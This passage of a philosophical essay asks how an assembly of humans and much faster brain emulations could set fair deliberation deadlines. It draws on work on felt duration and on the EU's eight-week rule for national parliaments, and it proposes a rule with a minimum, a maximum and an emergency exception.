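Suppose the assembly has to decide whether to renew an old computing centre's power contract, which ends in 90 days. Without renewal, the centre will close. It houses 5,000 retired emulations, who are assumed to run at half human speed because Hanson expects slow retirement to be very cheap. The assembly has 139 members at *k* = 1000, 100 humans, and one emulation at a tenth of human speed. Each member needs 30 days of its own time, including sleep and other work, to reach a view.

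| Clock | Deadline | Time for a human | Time for a fast member |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slowest participant's | 300 days | 300 days | 821 years |
| The median participant's | 43 minutes | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Each participant's own | 43 minutes, 30 days or 300 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Outside events | 90 days | 90 days | 246 years |
| Those most affected | 60 days | 60 days | 164 years |

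Delay helps the side that prefers what happens if nobody decides. The centre closes if the assembly is still debating on day 90, so delay helps the opponents of renewal. If the centre stayed open until the assembly voted to close it, delay would help the residents. The five clocks differ mainly in who can cause the delay.

If the slowest participant's clock set the deadline, the contract would run out 210 days before it, and the opponents would win without making an argument. They could arrange this in any debate by sending one very slow member.

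No single member can delay the median clock, but it gives the humans only 43 minutes. If 39 more members joined at human speed, the median would fall from *k* = 1000 to *k* = 1 and the deadline would lengthen to 30 days. Bostrom and Shulman worry that people could mass-produce minds to win votes. Under the median clock, people could also use this tactic to change the date of the vote.

If each member has a separate deadline, everyone can do the same amount of thinking, but the fast members must answer before any human has written a page. The slow members can then read and rebut those answers when the fast ones have no time left to reply. Sealing every answer until the last one arrives would prevent this, but the result would take 300 days.

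Deadlines set by outside events have the advantage that no member chooses them, provided the members can't control the events. The opponents can still win by prolonging the debate for 90 days. The power company could also help either side by changing the date.

The last clock gives the residents the time they need and leaves a month to carry out the decision. But the assembly first has to agree on who is most affected. Fast members who want the centre's electricity might say they are, because they live through a thousand times as much of the shortage. Whether they are right depends on how to measure the length of an experience.

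### Felt time and thinking time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an uploaded mind sentenced to four years in prison should serve calendar years or subjective years. At a speedup of *k* = 1000, four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in about 35 hours. They distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of time. A stimulant can make an hour seem longer, but the brain's basic computations probably run no faster. They state the principle that where the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, its subjective duration counts. They offer this principle as an illustration and say they don't argue for it.

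The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues that no known account of how time feels makes this principle plausible. He focuses on pain and examines two theories. According to the first, time seems slow when thoughts speed up relative to outside events, as they do for many people in car accidents. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling but sees no reason why faster thoughts alone should make a pain worse. Frightening thoughts might, but they would do so by making the pain more intense.

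The second theory treats consciousness as a series of separate frames, like a film, and holds that an event feels longer if it fills more frames. More frames might mean more pain if a person is briefly unconscious between them and a faster mind has shorter gaps. But if each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing every gap multiplies the pain by at most

1 + *y*/*x*

If the frames and gaps are equally long, a speed-up could at most double the pain. To make it a thousand times worse, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the frames. Mogensen adds that this explanation actually supports clock time, because under it the pain gets worse by taking up more clock time.

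Many people think subjective time is what matters because of a thought experiment in which a computer replays someone's whole life, once in an hour and once over decades. The person notices no difference, so both lives seem equally good. Mogensen replies by imagining a mind that feels one constant pain and remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. Every moment of a two-second pain would feel the same to this mind as every moment of a one-second pain, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

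The longest reply is *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It accepts the first theory but separates the thoughts a person has from the thoughts that make up the person. When only the thoughts a person has speed up, the mind races. When the others speed up too, the whole world seems to slow down, and on this view there is then more of a subject for the pain to happen to. If *E*(*t*) is how good or bad an experience is at clock time *t*, and *T*′(*t*) is the speed at which the subject unfolds, total wellbeing is

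∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

At a constant speed *k*, each minute of pain therefore counts *k* times. Mogensen objected that this works only if people are their thoughts more than their feelings, and the thesis concedes that the objection is credible. In a comment below the thesis, a reader argues instead that both kinds of time matter only as far as the affected person cares about them.

Another reply is that a processor with a lower clock speed mostly waits longer between steps. This reply assumes that experience stops during those waits. If it does, the fast and slow runs contain the same amount of pain even by clock time, which would restore the intuition about the replayed life without any theory of felt duration.

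A minimum deadline doesn't depend on who wins this dispute, because its purpose is to give members time to read, think and answer. Whether or not Mogensen is right about pain, a mind at *k* = 1000 can work through a thousand times as many arguments in a day as a human can, and the time a human needs to read a proposal is the same. Felt duration matters more for the longest wait an assembly may impose, because some members may be suffering under the law it is debating. On Mogensen's view, a year of that suffering counts as one year for every member, but on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle it counts as a thousand years for a member at *k* = 1000.

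Susser (2022) points out in *Decision Time* that a judgement can come too early because the relevant information doesn't exist yet. In his example, a message looks like a death threat until later posts show that it was addressed to a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. An assembly that tries out a new copying law may similarly have to wait months for the results, and a faster mind can't make them arrive sooner.

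### What each side loses

A year of human deliberation lasts 1,000 subjective years for a mind at *k* = 1000. Hanson expects emulated brains to grow inflexible with experience, so that after a few subjective centuries they can't compete with younger emulations and have to retire. If "a few" means 300 years, a working life lasts 110 calendar days, and a fast member's seat would have four holders in a year. The last would have to honour concessions that someone else made up to a thousand subjective years earlier. Hanson also suggests, by rough extrapolation from earlier eras, that the whole age of emulations might last only a year or two, so a year-long debate about their rights could end when little of that age was left.

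Retired emulations could still vote, so turnover is less serious for them than death would be. Pausing also addresses part of the complaint, because a member who runs for one subjective day per calendar day ages only a year during a year-long debate. But unless the people that member represents also pause, they will have lived through a thousand years in the meantime. The member could catch up by reading, but that would take time away from the debate. A simpler concession would be to let fast minds settle questions that affect only themselves at their own speed.

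Humans can't give a debate all their waking hours. In *Time is Political*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Lisa Herzog argues that many citizens lack the time and energy to learn about politics, think about it and discuss it. She hopes that a four-day working week could free half a day for public work. If that half day gave a person four hours a week, they would need eight weeks just to read the 480,000 words that an assembly of 240 can publish in one round.

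Bostrom and Shulman's worry about wars and seizures of property at digital speed also applies to peaceful change. If a society at *k* = 1000 rewrote its basic laws once every subjective century, humans would face a new set every 37 days, and someone who needed eight weeks to study each set would never catch up. People might also plan a career, a mortgage or a child's education around rules that would change hundreds of times before they retired.

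### The European Union's eight weeks

The European Union has a rule for a milder version of this problem. The European Commission has a large permanent staff to draft laws, while national parliaments must fit its proposals around their own business. Under a protocol to the EU treaties, at least eight weeks must pass between when a draft law reaches the national parliaments in the EU's official languages and when it goes on the agenda of the Council, where national governments vote. EU institutions may not reach an agreement on the draft during that time.

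The period starts only when the parliaments can read the text in their own languages, so a fast drafter gains nothing by publishing in a form that the slower side can't use. The Commission also leaves August out of the count, because parliaments are in recess. Both rules would suit a mixed assembly, which could start its clock when it has published a summary that humans can read in the time available, and pause it for holidays.

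The parliaments can use the eight weeks to object that a matter should be left to the member states. Each country has two votes, and objections carrying a third of the votes normally force a review of the draft. In 2012, parliaments with 19 of the 54 votes objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, though it denied that the objection was right. It could have kept the proposal instead and given reasons, so the rule guarantees slow bodies time to answer but not a veto.

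The protocol allows exceptions in urgent cases if the institutions state their reasons. In March 2020, the EU used this exception to adopt a law redirecting regional funds to the pandemic response 17 days after the Commission proposed it.

### A mixed rule

An assembly could combine these ideas in a rule with a minimum, a maximum and an emergency exception. Let *M* be the minimum, *X* the maximum, and *N* the time that the slowest members need for the question. The deadline is then

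*D* = the smaller of *X* and whichever is larger, *M* or *N*

A reasonable starting point would be *M* = 8 weeks and *X* = 16 weeks. At half a day a week, the minimum gives a human 32 hours for the question. Sixteen weeks is about 300 subjective years at *k* = 1000, so a fast member could just about start and finish the debate within one working life. To stop anyone from prolonging a debate by sending a slow member, the assembly would lend faster hardware to emulations slower than humans, and humans would then determine *N*.

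Once deliberation reached the maximum, the chair would call a vote even if members had more to say. Fast members would have reason to understate *N*, and any humans who wanted a delay would have reason to overstate it. The assembly could fix *N* in advance for each type of question, using records of how long humans took on similar questions.

| Question | *N* | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
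| Renew the computing centre's contract | 30 days | 8 weeks | The vote comes 34 days before the contract ends |
| Decide what rights copies have | 40 weeks | 16 weeks | The humans have had 40% of the time they need |
| Stop thieves who are copying minds today | Not applicable | Emergency procedure | A temporary measure starts at once |

The rule works well for the contract but less well for the rights of copies, because that vote comes before the humans are ready. The assembly could pass a temporary law after 16 weeks and reopen the question later, or divide the question into parts that humans can study in 16 weeks each. Either would be better than a permanent law that half the members had not had time to understand.

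The humans' eight-week minimum fits into a fast member's working life of 300 subjective years only if *k* is no more than about 1,960. At *k* = 10,000, eight weeks last 1,533 subjective years, or about five working lives. No single deadline would then give humans their minimum and let a fast member stay for the whole debate, so the fast members would have to pause or hand over their seats.

The emergency exception also becomes harder to limit as *k* rises. Suppose a society at *k* = 1000 faces a serious danger once every ten subjective years, which is once every 3.7 calendar days, or a hundred times a year. If each emergency measure lasted eight weeks while humans reviewed it, about 15 would be in force at any time, and most new law would come through the exception. Susser describes a similar concern raised by the political theorist William Scheuerman, who argues that power shifts from slow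 legislatures to fast executives as the world speeds up.

A strict definition of an emergency would help. The assembly could allow emergency measures only against harm that would become irreversible within the eight weeks, require published reasons as the EU does, and limit the number in force to three. That limit might stop the assembly from responding to a real fourth emergency. But many of the hundred dangers would probably threaten only the fast minds' own hardware, and the fast minds could deal with those at their own speed without using the exception. The limit would then apply only to measures that also bind humans.
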